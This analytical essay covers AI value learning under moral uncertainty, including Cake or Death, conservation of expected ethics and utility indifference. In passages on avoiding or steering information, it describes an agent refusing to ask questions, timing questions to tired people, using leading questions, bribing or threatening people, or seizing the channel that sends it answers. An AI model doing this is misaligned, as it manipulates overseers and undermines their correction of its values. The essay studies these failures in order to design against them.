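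P(w | e, a) is still an ordinary probability, like the courier's 0.6 chance of arriving, but the 0.82 is now a score and doesn't have to obey the rules of probability. We could double every entry in the table without changing any choice. We also can't recover the pool from V. Scores of 0.82 and 0.18 could come from weights of 0.82 and 0.18 on the two original functions, from weights of 0.64 on sickest-first and 0.36 on a function that gives 0.5 to treating either patient, or from certainty in a single function that assigns 0.82 and 0.18.

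None of this proves that the agent has no beliefs about correctness. Armstrong notes that we can formally model any agent that makes decisions as maximizing some utility function, so we should expect to be able to do it here. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a certain horse won yesterday, and a bookmaker thinks the horse won with probability 0.82. He can enter the ticket in his accounts as worth 82p, but he still has a belief about whether the horse won.

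We can also group the terms the other way, multiplying P(w | e, a) by P(C(u) | w) to get the probability that the agent is in world w and that u is correct. The rule then describes an agent whose goal is always to score highly on whichever utility function is correct, and whose uncertainty is all in its beliefs. The totals are the same because only the order of multiplication has changed.

One argument for fixed weights doesn't depend on correctness. *A fungibility theorem* restates a result Armstrong had described earlier, that an agent should maximize the expectation of a sum of its values, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. For example, an agent might care about two patients but have no fixed rate of exchange between them. In the morning it gives up three units of care for the sicker patient to gain one for the younger. In the afternoon it gives up one unit for the younger to gain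 two for the sicker. The sicker patient has then lost a unit of care, and the younger has gained nothing. Fixed coefficients, which are exchange rates rather than degrees of belief, would prevent this.

### Scale and weight

If we multiply every score in the youngest-first function by 5, an agent that is certain of that function will behave as before. MacAskill's definition of a cardinal moral theory allows for this. Such a theory fixes the ratios between differences in value, but we can multiply all its numbers by the same positive amount, or add the same amount to each, without changing the theory.

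An agent that is unsure between two utility functions is more sensitive to their scale. After the ethicist says "the sickest", treating the sickest is worth 0.818. Treating the youngest was worth 0.182, but the new scores raise that to about 0.91. The agent now treats the youngest, although it has learned nothing new about either patient or about ethics. It switches once the multiplier on the youngest-first scores passes 4.5. Adding a constant to youngest-first doesn't change the choice, as long as the agent's actions don't affect the weights, because it raises the value of both actions equally.

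In *Cake, or death!*, Armstrong describes the pool as a set of "normalised" utility functions, which assumes somebody has already chosen the scale. In his example, one function awards 1 for each cake the agent gives someone, and the other awards 1 for each death. The agent gives each function a probability of 0.5 and can produce either one cake or three deaths. If it can't ask which function is correct, it kills three people, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 1. The agent considers both functions equally likely, but it chooses death because its designer counted one death under the death function as equal to one cake under the cake function. If each function instead awarded 1 for the best outcome the agent could achieve under it, the agent would be indifferent. Dewey calls adding up utility functions "a moral uncertainty problem".

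A change of weight can cancel a change of scale. Suppose the designer multiplies youngest-first by k, divides its prior by k, and then divides both priors by their total, Z, so that they again add up to 1. A plan tells the agent what to do after each possible answer from the ethicist. For each answer, a function contributes the following to the plan's value:

its prior × the probability of that answer if it is correct × its score for what the agent then does

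For youngest-first, the k in the score cancels the k in the prior. The middle term doesn't change. Every plan's value is therefore its old value divided by Z, and the best plan remains the best, even when the plan involves learning. With k = 5, the agents compare as follows:

| | Original agent | Rescaled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest-first's score for treating the youngest | 1 | 5 |
| Prior for sickest-first | 0.50 | 0.83 |
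| Sickest-first after "the sickest" | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Sickest-first after "the youngest" | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Value of following her advice | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| Value of always treating the sickest | 0.50 | 0.83 |

These agents always make the same choices. Since k can be any positive number, their choices are compatible with any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

Offering the two agents bets doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose both functions originally give a certain prize a score of 1. The original agent thinks the ethicist will say "the sickest" with probability 0.55, so a ticket that wins the prize if she gives that answer is worth 0.55 of the prize. The rescaled agent gives that answer a probability of 0.78, but the prize now scores 5 if youngest-first is correct. To this agent, the ticket is worth 0.92 and the prize is worth 1.67, so the ticket is again worth 0.55 of the prize.

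Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. A farmer who would need money five times as badly in a drought will pay a lot for a ticket that pays out if there is a drought. An observer who assumes that money always matters equally to her will overestimate how likely she thinks a drought is. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) mentions a similar freedom in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a version of decision theory in which rescaling the probabilities can compensate for rescaling the utilities.

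To separate weight from scale, we have to look at something other than choices, such as the agent's forecasts. The two agents assign different probabilities, 0.55 and 0.78, to the ethicist saying "the sickest". If the designer has stipulated a fact that varies from case to case, he can count how often she gives that answer and see which forecast is closer.

### Exchange rates between moral theories

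On the weighting reading, rescaling a utility function has the same effect as changing its weight, so the designer can leave the scales alone and adjust only the weights.

On the stipulated-fact reading, the credence has to match the evidence, so the designer has to stipulate the scale separately. A hospital policy may put the youngest first without indicating how bad breaking it would be compared with breaking an alternative policy the hospital might have adopted. The designer could treat the two violations as equally bad, or use what the hospital would pay to avoid each of them. Even if Bostrom's envelope contains actual numbers, a 5 in one possible envelope needn't mean the same as a 5 in another, because doubling every number on either list wouldn't change the values it expresses.

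A moral realist can't simply pick a rate. If the agent is supposed to respond to what really matters, there has to be a fact about whether more is at stake if youngest-first is true than if sickest-first is. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds such comparisons arbitrary, because moral theories typically don't include a way to compare their units with those of other theories. He compares the theories to pounds and euros, which don't need a world currency behind them but can't be converted without an exchange rate.

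His example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the average. If one unit of each counts equally, the average view will have almost no influence on most choices, because giving one person among eight billion an extra unit raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. Any other exchange rate between the two seems even more arbitrary to him.

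MacAskill and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that different moral theories are often comparable. A natural method is to find something that both theories value and hold its value fixed. But they show that the result can depend heavily on what we hold fixed. Harry is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal. On the view they call Ordinary Morality, an animal's welfare matters 1/10,000 as much as a human's, and the chicken scores 99 and the vegetarian meal 10, because he would enjoy the chicken more. A rival view counts human and animal welfare equally:

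- If human welfare keeps its value and animal welfare rises to match, the chicken scores −9,900 and the vegetarian meal 10.
- If animal welfare keeps its value and human welfare falls to match, the chicken scores −0.99 and the vegetarian meal 0.001.

On these figures, Harry should choose the vegetarian meal once his credence in the rival view passes about 0.9% in the first case and about 99% in the second.

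MacAskill and colleagues treat the two versions as different theories and think that moral theorists should work out how much credence each deserves. The hospital agent's pool would then contain youngest-first twice, at scale 1 and at scale 5. If each version gets half of the 0.18 credence, treating the youngest is worth about 0.55, and the agent treats the sickest. The designer has to set this split, because the ethicist's answers are equally probable under both versions and so don't change it.

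A small share of the agent's credence can decide its choice. If 1% of its credence in youngest-first moves to a version with utilities 1,000 times as large, treating the youngest is worth about 2.0. MacAskill and colleagues find it somewhat plausible that the higher-stakes version will mostly determine what we should do, but they worry that this becomes fanaticism when our credence in that version is very small.

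For cardinal theories that can't be compared directly, they recommend variance voting, which gives every theory's scores the same variance, or average squared distance from their mean. In the hospital, this cancels the multiplication by 5, and the agent treats the sickest again. But if the designer calculates the variance over the available actions, an action the agent would never take can change its choice. Suppose the agent could also pour the dose away, which youngest-first scores at 0 and sickest-first at −9. This makes sickest-first's scores much more spread out, so equalizing the variances shrinks the difference it assigns between treating the sickest and treating the youngest. After weighting, sickest-first contributes 0.18 in favor of the sickest and youngest-first contributes 0.39 in favor of the youngest, so the agent treats the youngest.

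Gustafsson raises a more general problem that arises when an agent expects to learn. For example, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a bold option, worth 5 according to the theory that has become more probable and 1 according to the other.

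Someone who always follows the more probable theory will take the bold option whichever theory the paper supports. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper will support it, so the expected value of this policy according to that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for always taking the safe option. The same calculation applies to the second theory, so the policy is worse according to both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing their units. In this example the paper also determines which choice the person faces, but Gustafsson gives a more complicated example in which it doesn't.

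Variance voting fails in the same way. The bold option is better by 1 on the favored theory and worse by 3 on the other. Equalizing the variances makes these differences equal, so variance voting selects the bold option because the favored theory has probability 0.6. Gustafsson argues that other rules that avoid comparisons between theories have the same problem.

A value learner with a fixed exchange rate between the theories' scores won't choose a plan if another plan scores higher on every theory. It maximizes a single weighted sum of those scores, and the other plan would have a higher sum. This is a good reason for a designer to choose one rate and keep it, but it doesn't determine which rate to choose.

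### What the answer would be worth

The bookmaker may treat his ticket as worth 82p, but he would still want to know who won the race before selling it. Similarly, testing whether an agent would seek information about which utility function is correct before acting can distinguish a credence from a fixed blend of goals.

Suppose the hospital agent can learn which function is correct before it gives anyone the dose. If it acts now, its expected utility is 0.82. If it learns the answer first, it will treat the right patient and get 1, so learning the answer adds 0.18. If the agent's utility function is instead a fixed blend of the candidates, treating the sickest scores 0.82 in every world the agent might be in, so it has nothing to learn and shouldn't give up any utility to investigate.

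This can change what the agent does. Suppose it could also give each patient half of the dose, which both functions score at 0.85, and that investigating lowers the score by 0.1. An agent with a credence investigates, because 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 is more than 0.85. An agent with a fixed blend splits the dose immediately. If neither could investigate, both would split it, so we can't tell which kind of agent we have from its willingness to compromise.

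What counts as learning the answer depends on the reading. If the hospital's written policy is the designer's standard of correctness, consulting it is worth the full 0.18. On the moral-fact reading, the policy is worth nothing to the agent, because even a policy of treating the youngest first would leave its credence in sickest-first at 0.69 and its choice unchanged. A second, independent ethicist, as reliable as the first, would be worth about 0.06, because there is a 0.23 chance that she would say "the youngest" and change the agent's choice. On the weighting reading, either source is worth something only if the designer's rule makes the weights depend on it.

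But the weights in the original example do depend on the first ethicist. Before she answers, acting immediately is worth 0.5 and following her advice is worth 0.85, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.35 to hear her, even if we read the probabilities as weights. This shows that V depends on something the agent hasn't observed yet, but not that the agent believes one of the functions is correct.

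Suppose the 0.82 is the uncertainty that, in Armstrong's formula, can remain after the agent has collected all the morally relevant information. On the moral-fact reading, knowing the truth would still be worth 0.18, but the agent has no way to learn it. MacAskill and colleagues count arguments, intuitions and experiences as moral information if they ought to change someone's moral beliefs. More arguments wouldn't help here, though, because a full account of the world already includes every argument the agent will ever hear.

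On the stipulated-fact reading, this leftover uncertainty means that the designer hasn't finished defining "correct", so there is no answer for the agent to find. The weighting reading leaves no such gap in what the designer has specified.

In a fully described world, none of these agents would give up anything for more information, because there is none to get. We therefore can't use their willingness to investigate to decide how to interpret any uncertainty that remains.

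### When free information helps

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. His reasoning carries over to the hospital:

1. Without hearing the ethicist, the agent has to choose one action, and the best it can do is 0.5.

2. If it hears her, it could ignore her and take that same action. Averaged over her possible answers, this is still worth 0.5.

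3. It can also switch when her answer makes another action better. Choosing the best action after each answer is worth 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.89 = 0.85. The average can't fall, and it rises if some answer would change the agent's choice.

London and Mohseni list the conditions the theorem needs. The agent's actions must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, it must later choose as it now plans to, and its priors must satisfy some technical requirements. Free information can also hurt the agent when other people react to the agent having it. For example, a patient who takes a genetic test might lose her cheap insurance.

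On the moral-fact reading, that condition is easy to meet because the agent can't change which function is correct by asking about it. On the stipulated-fact reading, whether the condition is met depends on the stipulation. If the correct function is whichever one the ethicist names first, the agent may change the fact by how it words its question. On the weighting reading, nothing guarantees the second step of the argument, which assumes that the agent's present weights are the average of the weights it expects to have later. Bayes' theorem ensures this for credences, but a designer can write an update rule for weights that doesn't, and an agent with such a rule may gain by avoiding questions.

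MacAskill and colleagues use the same approach to estimate the monetary value of moral information. They imagine the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She can buy bed nets, which provide an extra year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. Or she can fund campaigns that would free 3,800 hens from cages for every $100. She is 99% confident that freeing hens has no moral value, but gives a 1% probability to the view that freeing one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy year, in which case the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years. Their expected value is 38,000 years, so she should buy the nets.

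If she could learn which view is right, she would have a 1% chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million years. Learning the answer is therefore worth 37,000 years in expectation, or $3.7 million at the price of the nets. If her budget were fixed at $10 million, she should be willing to spend about 27% of it on finding out.

Real moral inquiry won't make her certain. If she reads the philosophical literature and thinks its majority opinion is right 90% of the time, a majority in favor of the hens would raise her credence only to 8.3%. That is enough to change her decision, so the reading is worth about $2.3 million. It would be worth about $300,000 at 75% reliability and nothing at 70%, because she would then buy the nets whatever she read.

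These prices depend heavily on the reliability she assumes. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people estimate their chances of changing their minds from how often they have done so before. They also report the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that such changes may be a sign of overconfidence rather than learning. They accept that people often react too strongly to new moral arguments, but reply that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

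The value of learning the answer also depends on the scale of the utility functions. The foundation example assumes that a year of healthy human life has the same value on both views. In the hospital example, multiplying the youngest-first utility function by 5 while leaving the posterior at 0.82 and 0.18 raises the value of learning the answer from 0.18 to 0.82. An agent can therefore have well-founded credences and still not know how much inquiry is worthwhile if nobody has settled how the functions compare.

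### Refining values by refining options

London and Mohseni prove a theorem about the benefits of clarifying one's values before acting. In their main example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first they think only of dividing it or fighting over it. Then they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one division is much better for both than the others.

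They call this value refinement. The agent takes a broad option and distinguishes two versions of it that it hadn't considered. Their theorem for a single agent makes two main assumptions:

- The refinement reflection principle: the agent's current value for the broad option equals the value it expects that option to have after refinement.
- Refinement uncertainty: the agent gives some positive probability to the two versions turning out to differ in value.

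If refinement is free and the agent refines one of its best current options, the expected value of its best option strictly increases. Suppose the hospital agent values treating the sickest at 0.82, then realizes it could give the dose all at once or spread it over the night. It thinks it would be equally likely to do either, and that one would be worth 0.92 and the other 0.72, but it doesn't yet know which. The average is 0.82, as the reflection principle requires. Once the agent works out which version is better, it can choose that one and get 0.92.

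The reflection principle is a strong assumption for an agent whose first valuations are its designer's guesses. If the designer was too optimistic, the versions might turn out to be worth 0.72 and 0.52. The agent would still gain by choosing the better one, but it would get less than the 0.82 it had expected. The principle excludes cases in which the agent can predict such a shortfall.

The theorem also doesn't show that finding out which utility function is correct is worthwhile, because the agent with a fixed blend gains just as much from refinement and has nothing to learn about correctness. London and Mohseni contrast their approach with earlier work by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, which is closer to Dewey's value learner. Cyert and DeGroot treated people's uncertainty about their own values as uncertainty about an unknown quantity that they learn through Bayes' theorem.

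Refinement usually takes time, and London and Mohseni also consider a fixed penalty for each step. If each refinement is expected to help less than the one before, the agent should continue until the next one's expected benefit is smaller than the penalty. They also apply the approach to conflicts between two players, where Good's guarantee can fail. Refinement by one player can raise the expected joint payoff in the best equilibrium above zero, provided the players think their interests may turn out not to be completely opposed. It wouldn't help in chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

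Refinement can sometimes make weights and scales unnecessary. London and Mohseni consider an agent with two values, such as compassion and honesty, that favor different options. The usual solution is to weight each value. But the agent might discover a version of one option that is at least as good as every alternative by both values, and better by one of them. It could then choose that version without deciding how much each value counts.

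In the hospital, the agent might discover that half the dose is enough to cure either patient. If both functions give splitting the dose a score of 1, the agent should split it whether its weights are 0.82 and 0.18 or 0.5 and 0.5, and whether or not we multiply youngest-first by 5. London and Mohseni show that such a discovery has a positive probability if the agent's uncertainty covers a suitable range of possibilities, but it isn't guaranteed. If each patient needs the whole dose, the agent still has to choose between them, which requires a scale.

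## How an agent can gain by avoiding or steering information about values

An agent that is learning its own values can easily violate the conditions of Good's theorem, so free information can hurt it. Armstrong points out that an agent already has values when it starts learning new ones, and its existing values affect how willing it is to learn. Starting with no values wouldn't help, because the agent would have no reason to do anything, including learn.

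He illustrates the problem with several versions of a case he calls Cake or Death, after an Eddie Izzard sketch. The agent is the one from the discussion of scale, which gives equal probability to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Suppose it can ask its programmer which function is correct without giving anything up, and the answer will leave it certain. It can predict that it will bake a cake if the programmer says "cake" and cause three deaths if the programmer says "death".

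### Judging future choices by present weights

In Armstrong's formula, each utility function's weight is the probability that it is correct in the world the agent ends up in. The programmer's answer gives one function all the weight, so one cake is worth 1 if the answer is "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 if it is "death". The two answers are equally likely, so *Cake, or death!* calculates that asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The agent therefore asks, because making three deaths without asking is worth only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

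People often replace P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the agent's evidence so far and its action. This looks harmless, but the weights no longer depend on what the programmer says. Before asking, the agent has no idea which answer it will get, so both functions have a weight of 0.5 in every world:

- If the programmer says "cake", the agent bakes one cake, worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
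- If the programmer says "death", the agent makes three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Asking is now worth the average of these, which is 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. The agent judges its future self's actions by its present values, although its future self will have different ones. It expects to act on any information it gets about values, so that information can only make things worse by its present standards. An agent with a fixed blend of goals has no use for the information either, but receiving it does no harm because the agent will ignore it.

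The hospital agent could make the same mistake after hearing from the first ethicist. A second, equally reliable ethicist has a 0.23 chance of saying "the youngest", which would lead the agent to treat the youngest. Judged by its present weights, treating the youngest is worth 0.18 and treating the sickest is worth 0.82. The naive agent therefore values consulting her at 0.77 × 0.82 + 0.23 × 0.18, or about 0.67, compared with 0.82 for treating the sickest immediately. It would give up some expected utility to avoid hearing her, whereas an agent using the correct formula would give up as much as 0.06 to hear her.

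Dewey's value learner in *Learning What to Value* avoids this flaw by using the weights it would hold at the end of each history.

### When the agent already knows the answer

An agent that uses the correct formula can still gain by avoiding information. Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake", but its weights stay at 0.5 each unless it asks. Asking is then certain to lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. So the agent doesn't ask, and it kills three people even though it knows the programmer would have said "cake". Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

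If the agent could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would sacrifice up to 1.5 to have someone confirm that cake is good.

An agent that isn't sure of the answer can try to influence it. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use leading questions. It could also use the trolley problem, since people react differently to pulling a lever that sends a train into one person and to pushing someone in front of the train. The agent would describe whichever version gets the reaction it wants, then generalize from that. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

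According to *Cake, or death!*, the agent refuses to ask because P(C(u) | w) is badly designed. It changes when the agent hears an answer but not when the agent finds out what the answer would be. A commenter on the post suggests that the problem goes away if each world specifies what would happen under every strategy the agent might follow. Then even a world in which the agent never asks includes what the programmer would have said, so an agent that knows the answer would be "cake" can rule out the worlds where it would have been "death".

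This definition helps, but the designer still has to use the extra detail. If P(C(u) | w) is 0.5 for both functions in every world where the agent doesn't ask, including those where the programmer would have said "cake", the agent will still prefer not to ask.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Beliefs about ordinary facts shouldn't behave like this. Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that expecting to see evidence shouldn't change a belief. If an agent will probably see weak evidence for a claim, a small chance of strong evidence against it has to balance that. For example, the second ethicist has a 0.77 chance of raising the hospital agent's credence in sickest-first from 0.82 to 0.95 and a 0.23 chance of lowering it to 0.36. The average of the two results, weighted by those chances, is 0.82, where the agent started.

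Armstrong relates this to a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, roughly that an agent that knows what it will believe later should believe it now. He wants the same to be true of values, so that an agent that knows what it will value later already values it. He calls this requirement conservation of expected ethics:

For every utility function u and every action a: the expected value of P(C(u)) after a = P(C(u)) now

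Not asking also counts as an action. The requirement still allows the agent to learn a lot from one question. Asking can move the weight on the cake function from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided the agent considers the two results equally likely. But if the agent knows that the programmer will say "cake", the weight must already be 1. The agent then bakes a cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

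### Statements that combine values and facts

Even if no action changes the expected weight on any function, the agent may still gain by avoiding information. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn before it acts whether cake or death is the one it can make three of. It will then make three of that one, which is worth 1.5 because each function has a weight of 0.5.

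Now a reliable source tells the agent that the moral option is the hard one. When the agent finds out which option is hard, it will know that this option is also correct, and it will make one of it. Its expected utility has fallen from 1.5 to 1. The probabilities change as follows:

| | Before the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cake is correct and easy | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cake is correct and hard | 0.25 | 0.5 |
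| Death is correct and easy | 0.25 | 0 |
| Death is correct and hard | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The cake and death functions each have a total probability of 0.5 in both columns, so the requirement is satisfied whether or not the agent listens. But if cake is easy, listening lowers the probability that cake is correct from 0.5 to 0. The agent will avoid listening if that keeps the probabilities in the left-hand column. It would also try to hear that the moral option is the easy one, because its expected utility would rise to 3.

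Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement so that it also holds conditional on any fact f:

For every u, a and f: the expected value of P(C(u) | f) after a = P(C(u) | f) now

Suppose the agent knows the source would say that the hard option is the moral one. Then, if death is easy, the agent must assign probability 0 to death being correct, whether or not it listens. Likewise, if cake is easy, it must assign probability 0 to cake being correct. The agent will produce one unit of the hard option either way, so it gains nothing by not listening.

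In a footnote, Armstrong says that we may need to restrict which facts f can be. The hospital example shows why. Suppose the agent hasn't consulted anyone yet, and let f be the fact that the sickest patient gets the dose. If the agent plans to ask the ethicist and follow her advice, f implies that she said "the sickest", so the probability of sickest-first given f is 0.82. If it plans to treat the sickest without asking, f is certain from the start and the probability stays at 0.5. The requirement allows only one value for all plans, so it rules out this agent even though the agent is rational. We can avoid this by limiting f to facts that the agent's choice doesn't affect, such as whether death is easy.

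Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets the stronger requirement. One idea is to start with rough probabilities and adjust them until the equations hold, but he isn't sure this is possible in general. If we could build the agent, it would ask about its values only when the answer might help it act better. A designer might want a new agent to be more curious than that, but an agent given a bonus for learning would no longer meet the requirement. It might then avoid anyone likely to disagree with its earlier teachers, so that it doesn't "unlearn" what they taught it.

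### Would a Bayesian agent cover its ears?

An earlier version of the mixed case appeared on LessWrong, where commenters doubted that a Bayesian agent would avoid the statement. One imagined an action that is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1. A trusted person then says that it is worth 0.1. This lowers the agent's estimate of the action's value, but the agent has no reason to avoid hearing it, because ignorance wouldn't make the action any better.

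The objection holds if the source reports something that is already true. Suppose the agent doesn't know what the source will say, and thinks "the moral option is the hard one" and "the moral option is the easy one" are equally likely. Listening then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, compared with 1.5 for not listening. If the agent knows that the source will say "the hard one", and trusts the source, it should already believe that the moral option is the hard one. Its expected utility is then 1 whether it listens or not.

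The reply in the discussion was that we can't rely on this for every way of updating values. Suppose taking a cookie becomes wrong only when a child's mother says so. The child knows her mother would call it wrong, so she takes the cookie without asking. She has no false beliefs about the cookie or her mother. An agent whose values depend in the same way on what people have actually told it can gain by not listening.

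The mixed case is therefore not a problem for Bayesian reasoning as such. If the source's statement is evidence, an agent that avoids it makes the same mistake as the one that knows the programmer will say "cake" and doesn't update. If the statement helps make a function correct, avoiding it needn't be a mistake. Either way, the case is a useful warning to designers, because checking only that the average weight on each function stays the same wouldn't reveal the problem.

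### Dewey's footnote

To test the claim in *Learning What to Value* that the axioms of probability stop an agent from purposefully shifting its weights, let P(U | a) be the probability that U is correct if the agent takes action a, and let P(U | a, o) be the probability after it takes a and observes o. Averaging over everything it might observe gives:

the sum over o of P(o | a) × P(U | a, o) = the sum over o of P(U and o | a) = P(U | a)

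So once the agent has chosen an action, it can't expect the resulting observations to move its probability in a particular direction. But the footnote's claim also requires P(U | a) to equal P(U) for every action, which means that the correctness of U must be independent of what the agent does. The axioms don't imply this, just as they don't imply that the probability of a fire is independent of whether someone strikes a match.

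The agent in the earlier example knows the programmer would say "cake". The probability that cake is correct is 1 if the agent asks and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it will ask, its overall probability for cake is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. These numbers satisfy the axioms, but the agent can raise the probability to 1 by asking or lower it to 0.5 by not asking.

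Dewey's rule has the same gap. The designer specifies P₁, the probability of each history, separately from P₂, the probability of each utility function given a history. Any P₂ whose weights add up to 1 for each history can be combined with P₁ without violating the probability axioms. For example, the designer could give cake all the weight after every history in which the agent asks a question and half the weight after every other history.

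The missing premise is easy to overlook. For example, one commenter on *Cake, or death!* calls the conservation requirement itself an axiom of probability. The post more carefully describes the requirement as equivalent to the prior P(C(u)) being well defined "irrespective of any agent action".

We can't dismiss the agent that refuses to ask as incoherent either. As with any value learner, we can rewrite its pool as a single utility function on worlds, which assigns 1.5 to three deaths without having asked and 1 to a cake after asking. This preference is horrible but consistent. London and Mohseni note that arguments for coherence, such as Dutch book arguments, assume a settled utility function, and this agent has one. Their guarantee about learning one's values doesn't apply to this agent, because the agent violates their reflection principle by valuing a cake at 0.5 although it knows that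 it would value the cake at 1 if it asked.

P(U | a) can also differ from P(U) when the agent has no influence over which function is correct. Suppose programmers who favor cake tend to build inquisitive machines. An agent that asks a question then has some evidence that cake is correct, but asking doesn't make cake correct. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should consider such evidence when choosing an action. Armstrong avoids the dispute by relying on an intuitive understanding of what would happen if the agent chose a given action.

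### Which readings supply the missing premise

On the moral-fact reading, the agent can't make a utility function correct by asking or refusing to ask a question. *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* argues that conservation would hold automatically if morality were real and objective, and is otherwise something to aim for when designing moral systems. A commenter suggests adding "immutable" to "real and objective", because an objective fact can still change. Many realists think basic moral truths hold in every possible world, which would make those truths immutable too.

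But the designer still has to give the agent probabilities that respect this independence. An agent has misjudged its evidence if it considers the programmer a reliable guide to moral truth and knows the programmer would say "cake", but keeps its probability at 0.5. The moral-fact reading explains why this is a mistake, but a designer could still build an agent that makes it.

On the stipulated-fact reading, "correct" could mean what the hospital's written policy said last January, which the agent can't influence. But if "correct" means the ethicist's first answer, the agent may be able to influence it by choosing when to ask. Suppose she would say "the youngest" with probability 0.5 when she is rested and 0.7 at the end of a long shift. The courier has a 0.6 chance of reaching the sickest patient, who is in the other building. Asking her when she is rested is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 =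 0.8. Asking her when she is tired is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.88, so the agent waits until the end of her shift.

Every belief in that calculation may be accurate. The agent is right about the correct function, because her tired answer will be correct by the designer's definition. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if the agent can shift its expected result this way, and uninfluenceable if the correct function depends only on the environment.

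On the weighting reading, there is no fact about which utility function is correct, so no such fact can be independent of the agent's actions. The designer can still require the expected weights to stay the same whatever the agent does, and has good reason to if the agent might otherwise manipulate people. But this is a choice about how the agent should behave, because an agent with a different update rule could, without believing anything false, steer its weights towards the utility functions that are easiest to satisfy.

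### Compensating the agent for new values

Armstrong can't say how to build an agent that conserves expected ethics, so he also offers a design that doesn't use probabilities of correctness. This agent has one utility function, u, until a signal switches it to another, v. Armstrong wants the agent to be indifferent to the signal, so that it doesn't try to block or cause the switch.

The design grew out of an earlier attempt to stop an AI from interfering with its off button. Armstrong left the AI's beliefs alone and changed its utilities, so that it values a world in which it shuts down as much as one in which it keeps running. The alternative of making the AI falsely believe that nobody will ever press the button could have unpredictable and dangerous effects if the system is very intelligent.

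To extend this to changes of values, he passes the signal through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. This gives a clear meaning to what the agent would achieve if it were never switched. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes:

v − (the v it expects if the switch happens) + (the u it expects if the signal is blocked)

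The agent also keeps any constants left over from earlier switches.

Suppose the agent expects to score 10 on u if the signal is blocked and 30 on v if the switch happens. After the switch, its utility is v − 30 + 10, which it expects to equal 10. It expected 10 before the switch too, so it has no reason to block the signal or to seek it. If it could arrange to receive a different function on which it expected to score 100, it would still expect 100 − 100 + 10 = 10. It also gains nothing by making v easier to satisfy in advance, because any increase in the v it expects is subtracted. After the switch, the constants are fixed, so the agent maximizes v.

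We can apply this to the agent that knows the programmer will say "cake". Let u be its initial blend, which weights the two functions equally, and let the answer be the signal to switch to the cake function. If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it bakes one cake, worth 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, so it no longer has a reason to avoid the question.

But it has no reason to ask either, even if it doesn't know what the programmer will say. An agent with properly designed probabilities of correctness would give up as much as 0.5 to ask in that case, because asking is worth 2 and not asking is worth 1.5. The indifferent agent wouldn't give up anything to ask. It would also be indifferent between asking before and after killing three people, and if waiting were even slightly worse by its present values, it would kill them first.

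The agent doesn't plan for the switch. Suppose u counts the sick patients it treats, and it can either treat one today or wait and treat two tomorrow. It knows that it will almost certainly switch to v tonight. It compares one patient with two and waits, but by tomorrow it no longer cares about u and may treat neither. Armstrong proves that the agent will always act as if the signal will be blocked, although it knows that this is extremely unlikely.

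A commenter on LessWrong asked what this gains over giving the agent the false belief directly, since the agent makes the same strange plans either way. One advantage is that the agent's predictions stay accurate. If someone asked whether it would switch tonight, it could correctly answer that it almost certainly would.

Armstrong acknowledges that indifference has other drawbacks. The agent would sacrifice anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain by its present values, which he considers unavoidable. There must also be a limit to how much utility the agent can produce, because the formula subtracts one expected utility and adds another. The agent may have no motive to preserve the equipment that updates its values, and it could create other agents without that equipment. A designer could add a preference for learning. This would destroy the indifference, but Armstrong thinks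 the effects of the preference would be easier to calculate in this agent than in a general value learner.

The design also doesn't determine which values the agent should receive, and Armstrong considers this a much bigger problem. A value learner that assigns each utility function a probability of being correct can treat a surprising instruction as weak evidence, as the hospital agent might if it learned that the ethicist had mixed up two patients' charts. The indifferent agent resists changes that don't follow its update procedure, but it will accept any utility function that arrives through that procedure, however bad.

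## When correctness is fixed independently of the agent's actions

An indifferent agent has no reason to steer its learning, or to learn at all. Armstrong and colleagues look for learning processes that leave the agent curious but unable to steer its learning. Their agent learns its utility function and acts on it during a single lifetime. Its learning process assigns each utility function a probability given each complete history, as Dewey's P₂ does.

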